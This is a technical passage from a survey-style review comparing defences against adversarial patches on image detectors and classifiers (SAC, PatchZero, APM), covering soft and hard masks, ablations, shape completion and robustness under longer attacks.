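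The soft mask may also explain why APM works without PatchZero's stage 1. Chiang and colleagues train MaskNet from scratch and attack the whole pipeline from the first step. APM's gradient has the factor $g_j$ in place of $(1 - M_j)$, and $g_j$ never reaches exactly zero. If an untrained MaskNet outputs about 0.5 everywhere, the detector sees a darker image, and the attacker still gets a useful gradient from every patch pixel. PatchZero may therefore need two stages largely because of its hard threshold, although nobody seems to have tested this by training it with a soft mask.

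The drawback of a soft mask is that it lets some of the patch through. If MaskNet outputs 0.05 on a patch, the detector receives a faint copy with pixel values between 0 and 0.05. By comparison, changes of 8/255, or about 0.03, are enough to fool ordinary classifiers when they cover a whole image. A faint copy in a small region is surely much less harmful, and training lowers MaskNet's output further wherever the leak affects the detector. A hard mask completely removes every patch pixel it detects.

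### Learning to mask without the true mask

APM's objective contains no information about where the patch is. The loss rises if MaskNet leaves a harmful patch visible, because the detector then misses objects, and it also rises if MaskNet masks a pedestrian. MaskNet has to learn from these errors which pixels to remove.

There is some evidence that this indirect signal is enough. Chiang and colleagues compared the detector's internal features for attacked, masked and clean versions of the COCO test images. Masking reduced the average distance between attacked and clean features from 1.381 to 0.286, so the detector processes a masked image much as it would the clean one.

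The detection loss doesn't penalise masking errors that don't affect detection, so MaskNet can leave harmless parts of a patch visible or blank out an empty stretch of road. In tests with a printed patch, Chiang and colleagues found that APM sometimes covered only critical portions of it and still defeated the attack. That's acceptable for the detector used in training, but the parts left visible may still fool another detector that receives the same masked image.

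APM also learns less from weak patches than PatchZero does. If the inner attack produces an 80×80 patch that fails to hide anything, PatchZero still has 6,400 correctly labelled patch pixels to learn from. In APM the loss is already low, so the update does little to train MaskNet to mask the patch. With only 10 attack steps on COCO, some training patches are probably this weak.

The trainer gains little in return, because they place the patches and already know the true masks. Masks are only laborious to obtain when the training patches are real objects in photographs. Liu and colleagues needed three annotators to outline the printed patches in an existing photo collection.

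### Freezing and releasing the detector

Chiang and colleagues freeze the detector to protect its performance on clean images. They make an exception for transfer learning, where a developer adapts a pre-trained detector to a new, often small dataset. INRIA has only 614 training images, so overfitting is likely. The patched images can serve as extra training data for the detector.

MaskNet first trains alone, with the detector's weights frozen, until it converges. Both networks then train together with the same algorithm. If both trained from the start, MaskNet's random initial masks could ruin a good detector. The two-phase schedule also produced clearer masks.

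| Dataset and detector weights | Clean images (mAP) | Random-noise patches (mAP) | 30-step attack (mAP) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO, frozen | 52.0 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| COCO, released | 51.1 | 48.8 | 47.2 |
| INRIA, frozen | 83.0 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| INRIA, released | 87.8 | 92.2 | 89.4 |

On COCO, unfreezing the detector's weights lowers the score on clean images by 0.9 points and raises it under attack by 0.4, so there is little reason to do it. On INRIA, unfreezing them helps a lot. The undefended detector, which Chiang and colleagues had already fine-tuned on INRIA, scores 87.4 on clean images, 4.4 points more than APM with frozen weights. Because the detector is the same in both cases, MaskNet must be removing useful pixels from clean images. Freezing the detector therefore protects clean performance only if the masks are good.

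Part of the gain on INRIA may have little to do with masking. When its weights are trainable, the detector does better on people who carry noise patches than on people who carry none. Every patch in this test sits on a person, so the detector may have learned that a blanked square indicates a person. Chiang and colleagues suspect that ordinary adversarial training lets the detector use this shortcut, and argue that APM avoids it because a masked patch contains only zeros. But a black square still has edges, which a detector with trainable weights could learn to recognise.

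### How the three methods compare

| | SAC | PatchZero, stage 2 | APM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inner attack maximises | the error of the mask | the downstream model's loss, through the segmenter | the detector's loss, in practice by lowering its scores, through the segmenter |
| The segmenter learns from | the true mask | the true mask | the detection loss |
| Object or class labels | not needed | needed for the inner attack | needed for the weight update |
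| Downstream model in the loop | not needed | needed for the inner attack | needed for the inner attack and the weight update |
| Mask | hard, threshold 0.5 | hard, threshold 0.5 | soft, between 0 and 1 |
| Attack steps *N* in training | 200 | no separate figure; the tests use 100, or 20 for video | 10 on COCO, 30 on INRIA |

PatchZero needs labels for its attack, which pushes the classifier away from the right answer, but the segmenter's update uses only the mask. APM's practical attack lowers all scores and so needs no labels, but its update needs them to compute the detection loss. Without labels, a trainer using either method could probably substitute the downstream model's predictions on the clean image, at the risk of copying that model's mistakes.

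In PatchZero's stage 2, the downstream model affects only which patches the segmenter trains on. If these patches exploit one classifier's weaknesses, the segmenter gets less practice on patches that would fool another, but it still learns to mark every patch pixel. In APM, the detector affects both the training patches and the learning signal, so MaskNet isn't trained to remove a texture that only harms other detectors.

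Such textures seem to exist. When Chiang and colleagues optimised patches against RetinaNet and applied them to an undefended YOLO on INRIA, YOLO still scored over 81 mAP. It scored 84.9 with random noise, and their patches against YOLO itself reduced its score to almost zero. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a pixel-level loss, which compares the denoised image with the clean one, mainly hurt their denoiser's transfer to other classifiers. A true mask is a similar pixel-level signal, so I expect PatchZero's segmenter to transfer better than MaskNet.

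PatchZero's hardest test uses the same kind of attack as stage 2 of its training, with the same sigmoid replacing the threshold. A good score shows that the training worked against that attack, but is weaker evidence of robustness to attacks that use a different substitute for the threshold or a different loss. APM's tests also reuse its training threat model, mostly with more steps. SAC trains on mask-loss attacks but is tested on pipeline attacks, so a good score there is stronger evidence that robustness carries over to attacks not used in training.

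Xu and colleagues tested how well PatchZero transfers between attacks on ImageNet, using downstream-only patches. A segmenter trained on AutoPGD, a version of PGD that tunes its own step size, gave 81.1% accuracy against AutoPGD but 67.0% against Carlini–Wagner patches, which use a different optimisation method and look subtler. Training on Carlini–Wagner patches gave 77.4% against the same attack and 80.7% against AutoPGD. Training on subtle patches therefore transferred much better to conspicuous ones than the reverse. This favours inner attacks that produce hard-to-see patches, which a pipeline attack's objective rewards.

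This training can only help within the range of patches that the optimiser finds. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) reports a driving-simulator test in which SAC's and PatchZero's segmenters, retrained on noisy patches, removed such patches perfectly but missed a mosaic camouflage. That retraining used ready-made patches, so the result doesn't show how a full stage 2 would have performed. *PAD* (2024) avoids training on known attacks, on the grounds that defences that rely on them may become less effective against new ones.

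APM needs a good detector because it can only learn from errors that a better mask would fix. If the detector misses a pedestrian even in the clean image, the loss stays high whatever MaskNet does, and the update carries little information about the patch. With a weak RetinaNet, MaskNet tended to let the whole image through. PatchZero and SAC avoid this problem because they train against the true mask, which stays correct even when the downstream model performs badly. PatchZero still needs a reasonably good downstream model for its inner attack, since a patch may not need to be very adversarial to fool a poor classifier.

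## Ablations: what the adversarial step adds when all else is fixed

An ablation measures what one component of a method contributes by running the method with and without it. Only the SAC paper isolates self-adversarial training in an ablation. Liu and colleagues ran it on COCO and xView, a large dataset of overhead images. They started with the segmenter trained on fixed patches, then added self-adversarial training, and finally shape completion, which enlarges a partial mask to cover every square that could be the true patch.

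They optimised new patches against each version, using gradients through all of its components. Reusing one set of patches would have overstated the robustness of the later versions, because a retrained segmenter may easily find a patch that evades the pre-trained one. The scores are mAP under attack on 1,000 test images, averaged over three rounds of random patch locations.

| Dataset and patch size | No defence | Pre-trained segmenter | With self-adversarial training | With shape completion as well |
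|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO, 75×75 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 41.5 | 43.6 |
| COCO, 100×100 | 14.4 | 18.7 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| COCO, 125×125 | 9.9 | 13.1 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| xView, 50×50 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| xView, 75×75 | 7.1 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 23.0 |
| xView, 100×100 | 5.3 | 11.1 | 15.4 | 22.1 |

With 100×100 patches on COCO, the full defence adds 29.6 points. Pre-training accounts for 4.3 of these (15%), self-adversarial training for 21.8 (74%) and shape completion for 3.5 (12%). On xView, the full defence adds 16.8 points, of which pre-training accounts for 5.8 (35%), self-adversarial training for 4.3 (26%) and shape completion for 6.7 (40%). Shape completion contributes the most on xView only at this patch size; with smaller patches, pre-training contributes more.

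Comparing the segmenter before and after self-adversarial training isolates the effect of that training fairly well, because only the segmenter's weights differ. The U-Net architecture, the threshold, the detector and the form of the attack are the same. Shape completion is harder to judge this way because it adds thresholds that the attacker has to get gradients through. Some of its gain could come from a weaker attack rather than a better mask.

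One remaining confound is that the retrained segmenter had an extra epoch of training as well as a different kind of training. Liu and colleagues didn't train a control for an extra epoch on fixed patches. The extra epoch probably made little difference on COCO, since they had already cut the learning rate whenever validation results stopped improving, but it could explain part of the four-point gain on xView.

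### Why the adversarial step adds less on xView

The scores against an attacker who ignores the segmenter give a rough ceiling for each dataset, because SAC's masks should be nearly complete against such an attacker. With 100×100 patches, these scores are 45.0 on COCO and 23.2 on xView. After pre-training, SAC is 26.3 points below the ceiling on COCO and 12.1 points below it on xView. Self-adversarial training closes 83% of the gap on COCO but only 36% on xView.

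Shape completion then closes 78% of the remaining gap on COCO and 86% on xView, so it works about equally well on both datasets at this patch size. It accounts for a larger share of the improvement on xView mostly because the adversarial step left more to fix there.

Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so what follows is conjecture. The simplest explanation is that the xView segmenter got less adversarial training. One epoch took about four hours on xView and eight on COCO, with the same GPUs, number of attack steps and image size, which suggests that an xView epoch included about half as many patched images. If this is the reason, a second epoch on xView should close much of the gap.

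The images may also matter. Overhead photographs are full of small, dense detail such as roofs, vehicles and road markings, which may give an attacker more ways to make a patch look like its surroundings. If so, longer training would help less.

Shape completion should also do slightly better on xView, because Liu and colleagues tuned its settings on 200 xView validation images and used the same settings on COCO. Some of the remaining error on COCO would persist with any mask, because masking leaves black blocks that resemble televisions, traffic lights and suitcases. These are all COCO categories, and the detector sometimes reports the blocks as such.

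### How shape completion works

Suppose the defender knows that the patch is a square of *s* × *s* pixels. Shape completion compares the segmenter's thresholded mask $\hat{M}$ with the mask of every possible square of that size. The measure is the Hamming distance $d_H$, which is the number of pixels on which two masks disagree. A square with its upper-left corner at (*i*, *j*) is a candidate if

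$$\frac{d_H(\hat{M}, M^{s,(i,j)})}{s^2} \le \gamma,$$

where *γ* sets how much disagreement is allowed, as a fraction of the patch's area. The completed mask is the union of all the candidates.

If the true patch satisfies the condition, it is one of the candidates, so the union is guaranteed to cover all of it. The union is also the smallest mask with this guarantee, since any candidate could be the true patch. When the patch size is unknown, Liu and colleagues repeat the procedure for several sizes and combine the results. They use 25, 50, 75 and 100 pixels for xView, and add 125 for COCO. The calculation is fast because running totals of the flagged pixels give the count inside any square from four look-ups.

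The guarantee assumes one square patch whose size is on the list, as was true of every patch in the ablation. For other shapes, Liu and colleagues combine the completed mask with the segmenter's original one. The guarantee also assumes that the segmenter's mask is close enough to the true one, which no theorem ensures under attack. Self-adversarial training is meant to make this likely, so the two components depend on each other.

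The condition has a simpler form. Let *I* be the number of flagged pixels inside a candidate square and *O* the number outside it. The masks disagree on the *s*² − *I* pixels that the segmenter missed and on the *O* pixels it flagged elsewhere. Substituting these gives

$$I - O \ge (1-\gamma)\,s^2.$$

Each flagged pixel outside the square therefore cancels one inside it.

A low *γ* often produces no candidates, and a high one covers too much of the image. Liu and colleagues therefore start low and raise *γ* in up to 15 steps:

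$$\gamma_t = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,t-1}.$$

The search stops as soon as any size on the list produces a mask. If none does by step 15, the image goes to the detector unmasked. The table shows how many net flagged pixels, *I* − *O*, a square needs at selected steps. These numbers and the examples below are calculations from the published formulas, not results that Liu and colleagues report.

| Step | *γ* | 25×25 square | 50×50 square | 100×100 square |
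|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.100 | 563 | 2,250 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 0.784 | 136 | 541 | 2,161 |
| 8 | 0.926 | 47 | 186 | 742 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 23 | 91 | 364 |
| 15 | 0.994 | 4 | 16 | 62 |

At the last step, the threshold for a 100×100 patch is 61.04 net pixels. Shape completion can therefore cover the whole patch even if the segmenter finds only 62 of its 10,000 pixels, as long as it flags nothing else. This is how shape completion can restore a mask that an attacker has almost erased.

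Liu and colleagues' tuning results suggest that such low thresholds are useful. On the xView validation images with 100×100 patches, the score under attack was 15.2 mAP when the search ended after 5 steps and 17.5 when it ended after 10. Extending the search to 15 steps didn't help at that size, but it raised the score for 50×50 patches by just under two points.

### When the search stops too early

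The position of the flagged pixels matters as much as their number. If 64 correctly flagged pixels are spread evenly over a 100×100 patch, no smaller square contains enough of them, so the search continues to step 15 and covers the patch. If they form one 8×8 block, a 25×25 square reaches its threshold at step 8 and the search stops there, leaving a mask about 44 pixels across that covers less than a fifth of the patch.

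The formal guarantee still holds at each fixed *γ*, but it doesn't help here because the search stops before step 15, when the true patch would have become a candidate.

Finding more of the patch can even make the result worse. Suppose the segmenter flags one whole 50×50 quarter of the patch and nothing else. That is 2,500 pixels, above the 2,250 needed at step 1, so the search stops immediately with a mask only slightly larger than the quarter, and almost three quarters of the patch reaches the detector. An attacker could optimise the patch so that the segmenter marks only one corner.

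Liu and colleagues didn't try an attack with such a decoy target. Their strongest attack treats the search over *γ* as non-differentiable, so PGD gets no gradient for making the search stop early. They noticed that patches optimised against the full defence contain more structured noise than those optimised against the segmenter alone, and they interpret this as an attempt to fool shape completion. It is unknown whether the structure exploits early stopping.

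Completion would also fail if the segmenter perfectly marked two distant patches of 10,000 pixels each. Each patch would have as many flagged pixels outside it as inside, so neither would become a candidate and the completed mask would be empty. Both patches would then reach the detector, unless the defender also kept the segmenter's original mask. Liu and colleagues chose a single-patch setting, but this failure is consistent with the statement in *RADAP* that completion makes SAC less effective against several patches at once.

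The low thresholds can also produce false masks on clean images. Four stray pixels in one 25×25 window can trigger a mask at step 15 if the segmenter flags nothing elsewhere. If the four form a 2×2 block, the squares that contain them together cover 48×48 pixels, so a 4-pixel error becomes a 2,304-pixel one. SAC's unchanged clean score suggests that harmful cases are rare. Scattered errors are less dangerous because they cancel one another.

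### Shape completion without self-adversarial training

The most important missing run is a pre-trained segmenter with shape completion but no self-adversarial training. When an ablation adds components in a fixed order, it measures each component's gain only on top of the earlier ones. Self-adversarial training adds 21.8 points on COCO without shape completion, but the gain could be quite different in the full defence, which includes shape completion.

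How much the adversarial step adds depends on what the pipeline attack leaves of the pre-trained segmenter's mask. If the attack erases the mask, shape completion has nothing to enlarge. The missing run would then score about as badly as the pre-trained segmenter alone, and the adversarial step would add about 25 points in the full defence. If the attack usually leaves 62 well-spread pixels, shape completion could recover much of the lost accuracy by itself, and the adversarial step would add far less. A score of 18.7 is compatible with both cases, because a few dozen masked pixels would hardly weaken the patch.

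*RADAP*, which studies face recognition, comes closest to testing this. Its segmenter trains only on fixed patches. Its filling rule divides a 112×112 image into 64 cells and blanks a whole cell if the segmenter flags more than 14 of its 196 pixels; otherwise, it leaves the cell unchanged. Under a pipeline attack, the rule raised accuracy from 16.5% to 82.9% for patches shaped like glasses and from 4.6% to 81.8% for those shaped like a respirator. Exact masks gave 91.4% and 87.5% against patches optimized without accounting for the segmenter.

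There are good reasons to doubt that a filling rule can replace most of what adversarial training provides, even though these results suggest it can. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas SAC's attacker can choose any colour. *RADAP* also describes a smooth stand-in for the segmenter's 0.5 threshold but doesn't mention one for the filling rule's threshold. Without a stand-in there, PGD would get little or no useful gradient through the mask.

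Another result in the same paper suggests that the pipeline attack was weak. Against SAC, with patches of random irregular shape, accuracy was 26.3% under the pipeline attack and 21.8% under the attack that ignored the segmenter. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, since they can always use the simpler attack. The *RADAP* results make the missing run more interesting, but they are weak evidence about its outcome.

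### What else the ablation leaves out

The standard deviations in SAC's ablation, between 0.1 and 0.9 points for the defended versions, only reflect changes in patch location. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs with different random seeds. The results for the three patch sizes on each dataset can't substitute for repeated runs, because they come from the same trained segmenter and a lucky run would raise all three. Luck is unlikely to explain the 21.8 points on COCO, but it could account for some of the four points on xView.

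They also didn't test the longer self-adversarial training that they suggest. A curve of robustness against training time would show whether the xView segmenter was undertrained and whether it starts to overfit to the inner attack.

The ablation also doesn't compare different inner attacks. A run with fresh patches that attack the detector would have separated the benefit of seeing new patches from the benefit of seeing patches aimed at the segmenter. A run with a pipeline attack would have tested the main design difference between SAC and PatchZero. The effect of that difference can't be isolated from the published scores, because the two defences also differ in their segmentation networks, their datasets and how they repair the mask.

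### The gaps in PatchZero and APM

Xu and colleagues claim benefits for PatchZero's two-stage scheme without showing data to support them. Their paper has no training curves and no table comparing stage 1 alone with both stages under a pipeline attack.

Their results allow a rough comparison on ImageNet against the weaker, downstream-only attack. Segmenters trained only on patches from this attack gave accuracies of 81.1% against PGD, 81.1% against AutoPGD and 77.4% against Carlini–Wagner patches. Segmenters also trained on pipeline attacks gave 75.6%, 76.8% and 74.2%.

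Stage 2 therefore seems to lower the score against the simpler attacker by three to six points, which would fit the forgetting that Bayer and colleagues observed. The comparison is loose, though, because each of the stage 1 segmenters faced the same attack it had trained on, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the others did too. The comparison also doesn't measure the benefit of stage 2. To do that, Xu and colleagues would have to run the pipeline attack on a stage 1 segmenter and compare the result with the 55.5% that the two-stage version scored under PGD.

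In their ablations of APM, Chiang and colleagues vary the number of attack steps in training, freeze or unfreeze the detector's weights, and change the size, shape and position of the patches at test time. All of these versions train on re-optimised patches, so none shows what the re-optimisation adds.

One of Chiang and colleagues' baselines isolates the contribution of the segmenter, MaskNet. It uses the same inner attack but has no MaskNet, and adversarially trains the detector itself. On COCO, after 30 attack steps, the undefended detector scored 26.1 mAP, this baseline 41.9 and APM 46.8. Adversarial training without a segmenter thus achieved about three quarters of APM's gain. By contrast, in Liu and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, adversarially training the detector added only 4.2 points against 100×100 patches. The two experiments use different detectors and different attacks,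 and Chiang and colleagues' attack is much shorter, so their baseline may look better than it is. Training MaskNet once on a fixed set of patches would isolate the adversarial step, and would take less compute than any of the ablations they ran, because it needs no inner attack.

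## Longer attacks at test time than in training

Developers keep *N*, the number of attack steps used to make each training patch, fairly small because a large *N* makes training slow. An attacker can run as many steps as they like, and some models have much higher error under longer attacks. Rao and colleagues' patch-trained classifier, for example, had about three times as much error after 1,000 steps as after 100.

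The most direct evidence comes from APM. Chiang and colleagues kept *N* fixed and varied *M*, the number of steps at test time, leaving the rest of the attack as it was in training. They compared APM's mAP with that of their adversarially trained detector, which has no MaskNet.

| Dataset and training steps | Test steps *M* | Undefended detector | Adversarially trained detector | APM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
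| COCO, *N* = 10 | 10 | 34.7 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| | 20 | 29.1 | 43.3 | 46.8 |
| | 30 | 26.1 | 41.9 | 46.8 |
| INRIA, *N* = 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| | 30 | 0.5 | 77.8 | 89.4 |
| | 50 | 0.0 | 67.8 | 88.6 |
| | 100 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 88.3 |

On INRIA, APM and the adversarially trained detector tie at 10 steps. By 100 steps APM has lost 1.8 points and the detector 41.5.

The COCO test is less informative because 30 steps is too short. The attack hadn't converged even on the undefended detector, which lost another three points between 20 and 30 steps. On INRIA, the undefended detector had fallen to zero by 50 steps.

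A different problem with the INRIA scores is that APM does better under attack than on clean images (87.8). The detector may have learned to treat a patch or a blanked square as a sign of a person. Random-noise patches give a fairer baseline because they offer the same clue. Against that baseline, APM loses 3.9 points at 100 steps and the adversarially trained detector loses 46.8. With frozen detector weights, APM scored 83.7 at 10 steps and 82.0 at 30, the longest attack in that test.

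Smooth patches give similar results. When the attack went from 10 to 100 steps, the version of APM trained on both rough and smooth patches fell from 90.3 to 88.8 against rough patches and from 89.8 to 89.0 against smooth ones. Smooth patches take longer to optimise, so short tests are especially misleading for them. The undefended detector still scored 52.4 after 10 steps of a smooth attack, but 1.7 after 100.

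### Training with more steps

Chiang and colleagues then retrained both defences on INRIA with *N* = 50 and *N* = 80, and attacked them for up to 300 steps.

| Test steps *M* | Detector, *N* = 50 | APM, *N* = 50 | Detector, *N* = 80 | APM, *N* = 80 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 97.4 | 87.4 | 97.6 | 86.2 |
| 100 | 73.7 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 86.1 |
| 200 | 65.0 | 84.4 | 67.2 | 84.2 |
| 300 | 56.8 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 82.9 |

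The detector's robustness depends heavily on *N*. With *N* = 50 it loses almost 24 points by step 100, while with *N* = 80 its score holds until step 100 and drops 30 points by step 200. Its score of 97.4 is 15 points above its score on clean images, so at that attack length the patches were helping it find people. It seems to have overfitted to patches optimized for roughly as many steps as those it trained on.

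APM's score falls by only about three points as the test-time attack grows from 50 to 300 steps. Training with 30 steps was enough for it to resist 100-step attacks of the same kind, and training with more steps didn't make it more robust. At *M* = 100, the original version with *N* = 30 scored 88.3, against 85.0 for *N* = 50 and 86.1 for *N* = 80. The versions trained with more steps also scored about four and a half points lower on clean images. One possible reason is the conflict described earlier for SAC, in which a stronger inner attack trains the segmenter to mask real background. Random variation between training runs could also explain differences of this size.

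### Why attack length might stop mattering

Chiang and colleagues explain APM's flat curve by noting that if MaskNet outputs zero over the whole patch, the detector receives zeros there, whatever colours the attacker chose. More attack steps can then help the attacker only by changing the mask. A detector without MaskNet always receives the patch, so each extra step gives the attacker another chance to find colours that the detector hasn't been trained to ignore.

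They support this by inspecting the masks. On COCO, APM tended to remove patches completely whether the attack had run for 10, 20 or 30 steps. Their comparison of YOLO's internal features, described earlier, also fits this account, since masking removed 79% of the average distance between attacked and clean images.

This is decent evidence that the masks remove most of the patch's influence. It is weaker evidence about attack length, because the figures are averages that aren't broken down by *M*. Some of the remaining distance must also come from the objects behind the patch, which even a perfect mask would hide. Measuring the distance with the true mask would show how much is due to patch pixels that MaskNet missed. The average could also be low even if masking failed completely on a few images. Chiang and colleagues show some of these failures, including masks that leave part of the patch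 visible and cases where several patches overlap.

### The RetinaNet result

APM did much worse when Chiang and colleagues repeated the INRIA test with RetinaNet in their supplement, again with trainable detector weights. It scored 63.0 mAP at 10 attack steps, 41.7 at 30, 32.1 at 50 and 19.7 at 100. The undefended RetinaNet scored 6.5 at 10 steps and below 2 at the longer lengths, so APM still helped, but it protected less as attacks got longer.

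With a 10-step attack, this defence scored only 3.4 points below its clean score of 66.4, so stopping the tests there would have made it look successful.

Chiang and colleagues think MaskNet learned little about patches from the pre-trained RetinaNet because RetinaNet was too weak. It scored 71.1 on clean images, against 87.4 for YOLO. In failed cases, MaskNet tended to let the whole image through.

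The claim about the masks is convincing. If MaskNet lets everything through, the system is just an adversarially trained detector, and the results are consistent with that. The score drops by 69% between 10 and 100 steps, compared with 46% for the YOLO detector without MaskNet. RetinaNet with APM also scored 80.8 on people carrying noise patches, 14 points more than on people carrying none, so it was probably using visible patches as a clue.

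It's less clear that a weak detector was the cause. Ten attack steps lowered the undefended RetinaNet's score from 71.1 to 6.5, so the patches caused most of its errors under attack. MaskNet could have removed most of those errors by masking the patches, which should have given it a strong training signal. APM also worked with YOLO on COCO, where YOLO's clean score was only 52.3, although COCO is a harder test with 80 classes.

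Other explanations are possible. The RetinaNet attack used a different objective, based only on class scores, and the joint training phase may have let the detector adapt to visible patches before MaskNet had learned to remove them. Repeating the test with frozen weights, or with a better RetinaNet, would help distinguish between these explanations.

Whatever the cause, the segmenter was already failing at the training length. Chiang and colleagues used the same settings as for YOLO, so *N* was 30, and at *M* = 30 the score was already 25 points below the clean one. The result therefore shows that the APM recipe can fail to produce a good segmenter, not that a good segmenter fails under longer attacks.

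### What SAC and PatchZero were tested on

The papers on the other two defences don't report tests at different attack lengths. Liu and colleagues trained and tested SAC with 200-step attacks, though the test attack had a different target from the training attack. Their two additional attacks, DPatch and MIM, also ran for 200 steps.

Their adversarially trained detector had a harder test in this respect. It was trained on patches made with 30 steps of size 0.067 and tested on patches made with 200 steps of size 0.01. Both attacks can move a pixel by about 2.0 in total, but the test attack takes nearly seven times as many steps and can adjust the colours more finely. Such detectors deteriorated quickly in the APM experiments, so this mismatch may account for part of SAC's large lead over adversarial training on COCO. Training the detector with 200 steps would have taken far more compute.

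Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero with 100 steps on images and 20 on video. Their PGD attack on ImageNet used steps of 0.01, so a pixel can move by at most 1.0, which is just enough to go from black to white if every step points the same way. In practice the gradient's sign changes along the way, and many pixels will fall short of the colour the attacker would want. A run of 500 or 1,000 steps could plausibly find stronger patches. The video attack's step size of 0.2 lets pixels move far enough, but 20 coarse steps is a short search.

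### What a flat curve can hide

A flat curve means that extra steps of one particular attack, run in one particular way, stopped helping. Of the several possible explanations, the most favorable to the defender is that the attack has converged and no patch is much stronger than the one it found.

The attack may be aimed at the wrong target. In Chiang and colleagues' transfer test, described earlier, an undefended YOLO scored 81.6 against the shortest attack on RetinaNet and 83.5 against the 50-step one. Its score did not fall with the longer attack, even though a direct attack reduces it to zero.

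Local gradient smoothing (LGS), an older defence that looks for high-frequency noise, scored 44.4, 44.1 and 44.0 at 10, 20 and 30 attack steps in Chiang and colleagues' COCO test, an even flatter curve than APM's. But Chiang and colleagues had optimised those patches on images that LGS had not processed. When Liu and colleagues attacked LGS with gradients that took it into account, its COCO score fell from 35.2 to 15.9, barely above the 14.4 of an undefended detector. APM's curve is better evidence of robustness because the attacker had MaskNet's gradients.

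The optimiser may also get stuck. Croce, Singh and Hein report in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that attacks on ordinary segmentation networks sometimes stopped making progress whichever loss they used. The gradients were still useful, since accuracy eventually fell to zero when the attacker could make larger changes. They therefore start with twice the permitted change, reduce it to one and a half times, and finish at the real limit. With 300 steps in total, this schedule almost always beat both a single 300-step attack and three 100-step attacks from different random starts.

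This method doesn't apply directly to patches, because a patch attacker can already use any colour. An attacker could instead start with a larger patch and gradually shrink it. The check for useful gradients doesn't apply either, because a working defence blanks out more of the image as the patch grows, so the score falls to zero whether or not the attacker's gradients are useful.

Too few random starts can have the same effect. Suppose that 5% of starting patches lead to a successful attack on a given image and the rest never do, however long the attack runs. Running one attack for ten times as long would still succeed about 5% of the time, while at least one of 20 independent starts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Liu and colleagues ran three rounds, but they used a different patch location each time and reported the mean. A restart test would keep the location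 fixed and count the worst result for each image.

The APM tests show a small sign of imperfect optimisation. The adversarially trained detector with *N* = 80 scored 67.2 after 200 attack steps and 68.3 after 300. An attacker who kept the most damaging patch found so far could not do worse with more time. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that the attack used its last patch instead of its best one.

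### Losses that waste attack steps

Plain cross-entropy wastes steps on pixels that are already misclassified, as explained earlier for SAC's inner attack. Croce and colleagues derive this from the gradient. For a segmenter with two labels, let *p* be the probability it gives to a pixel's correct label. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixel's raw score (the input to the logistic function) has size 1 − *p*, so the pixel's influence on the attack keeps growing as *p* falls, even after the pixel is misclassified.

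They propose two alternatives. Masked cross-entropy drops every pixel that is already wrong. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions, has a gradient that vanishes as *p* approaches zero. For two labels its size works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, p\,(1-p)\, \ln\frac{1+p}{p}.$$

The table gives the influence of a single pixel under each loss, calculated from these formulas.

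| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 (right) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| 0.6 (right) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.118 |
| 0.3 (wrong) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.154 |
| 0.01 (wrong) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.023 |

Under cross-entropy, a badly misclassified pixel has ten times the influence of a confidently correct one. Under Jensen–Shannon, it has less influence than the confidently correct one, and pixels near the threshold have the most. Masked cross-entropy may oscillate, because the pixels it drops can become correct again. SegPGD, by Gu and colleagues, is a compromise that increases the weight on wrong pixels as the attack proceeds. At step *t* of *T*, wrong pixels have weight (*t* − 1)/(2*T*) and correct pixels have the remainder, so halfway through a long attack the weights are about 0.25 and 0.75.

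The choice of loss can matter more than the number of steps. Croce and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained network for 300 steps with different losses, letting every pixel change by up to 12/255. The network labelled 56.6% of pixels correctly under CosPGD, 45.3% under SegPGD, 38.6% under Jensen–Shannon and 31.5% under masked cross-entropy. They found that going from 300 to 500 steps strengthened the attack too little to justify the extra computation.

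These results apply most directly to SAC's inner attack. The pipeline attacks used to test all three defences instead maximise the downstream model's errors. APM's attack on YOLO lowers the sum of objectness times class score. A box that is already hidden adds almost nothing to the gradient, so the attack avoids this kind of wasted effort.

The attack may have the opposite weakness, spending too many steps on doubtful boxes and too few on the people the detector is most sure about. YOLO's objectness *o* comes from a logistic function, so a box's influence through its objectness is proportional to *o*(1 − *o*). That is 0.25 for a doubtful box with *o* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 for one with *o* = 0.99. This can't be a severe problem, because the same attack reduces an undefended YOLO to zero on INRIA. Still, minimising −ln(1 − *o*) instead would make each box's influence proportional to *o*.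 Repeating the 300-step test with that loss would take little compute and would show whether APM's curve stays flat.

### Longer attacks on other segmentation networks

No one seems to have tested SAC or PatchZero against attacks of different lengths since they were published, so the best further evidence comes from related networks. Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the architecture that PatchZero uses, to label street scenes from Cityscapes. They used PGD with 3 or 7 steps in training and up to 100 in testing. The scores are the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

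| Steps in training | 10 test steps | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 |

After 10 attack steps at test time, the network with the shorter training attack looks slightly better. After 100, it has almost no robustness left, while the other has lost about three points. The four additional attack steps in training account for nearly all of this gap. The effect is much weaker on another dataset, PASCAL VOC, where the two networks score 13.9 and 17.0 after 100 steps.

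Even a 100-step test can overestimate robustness. DDC-AT, an earlier adversarial training method for segmentation, scored 28.5 on PASCAL VOC under a 10-step attack and 10.5 under a 100-step attack in Gu and colleagues' tests. Croce and colleagues reduced the score to 0.0 with 300-step attacks and their better loss functions.

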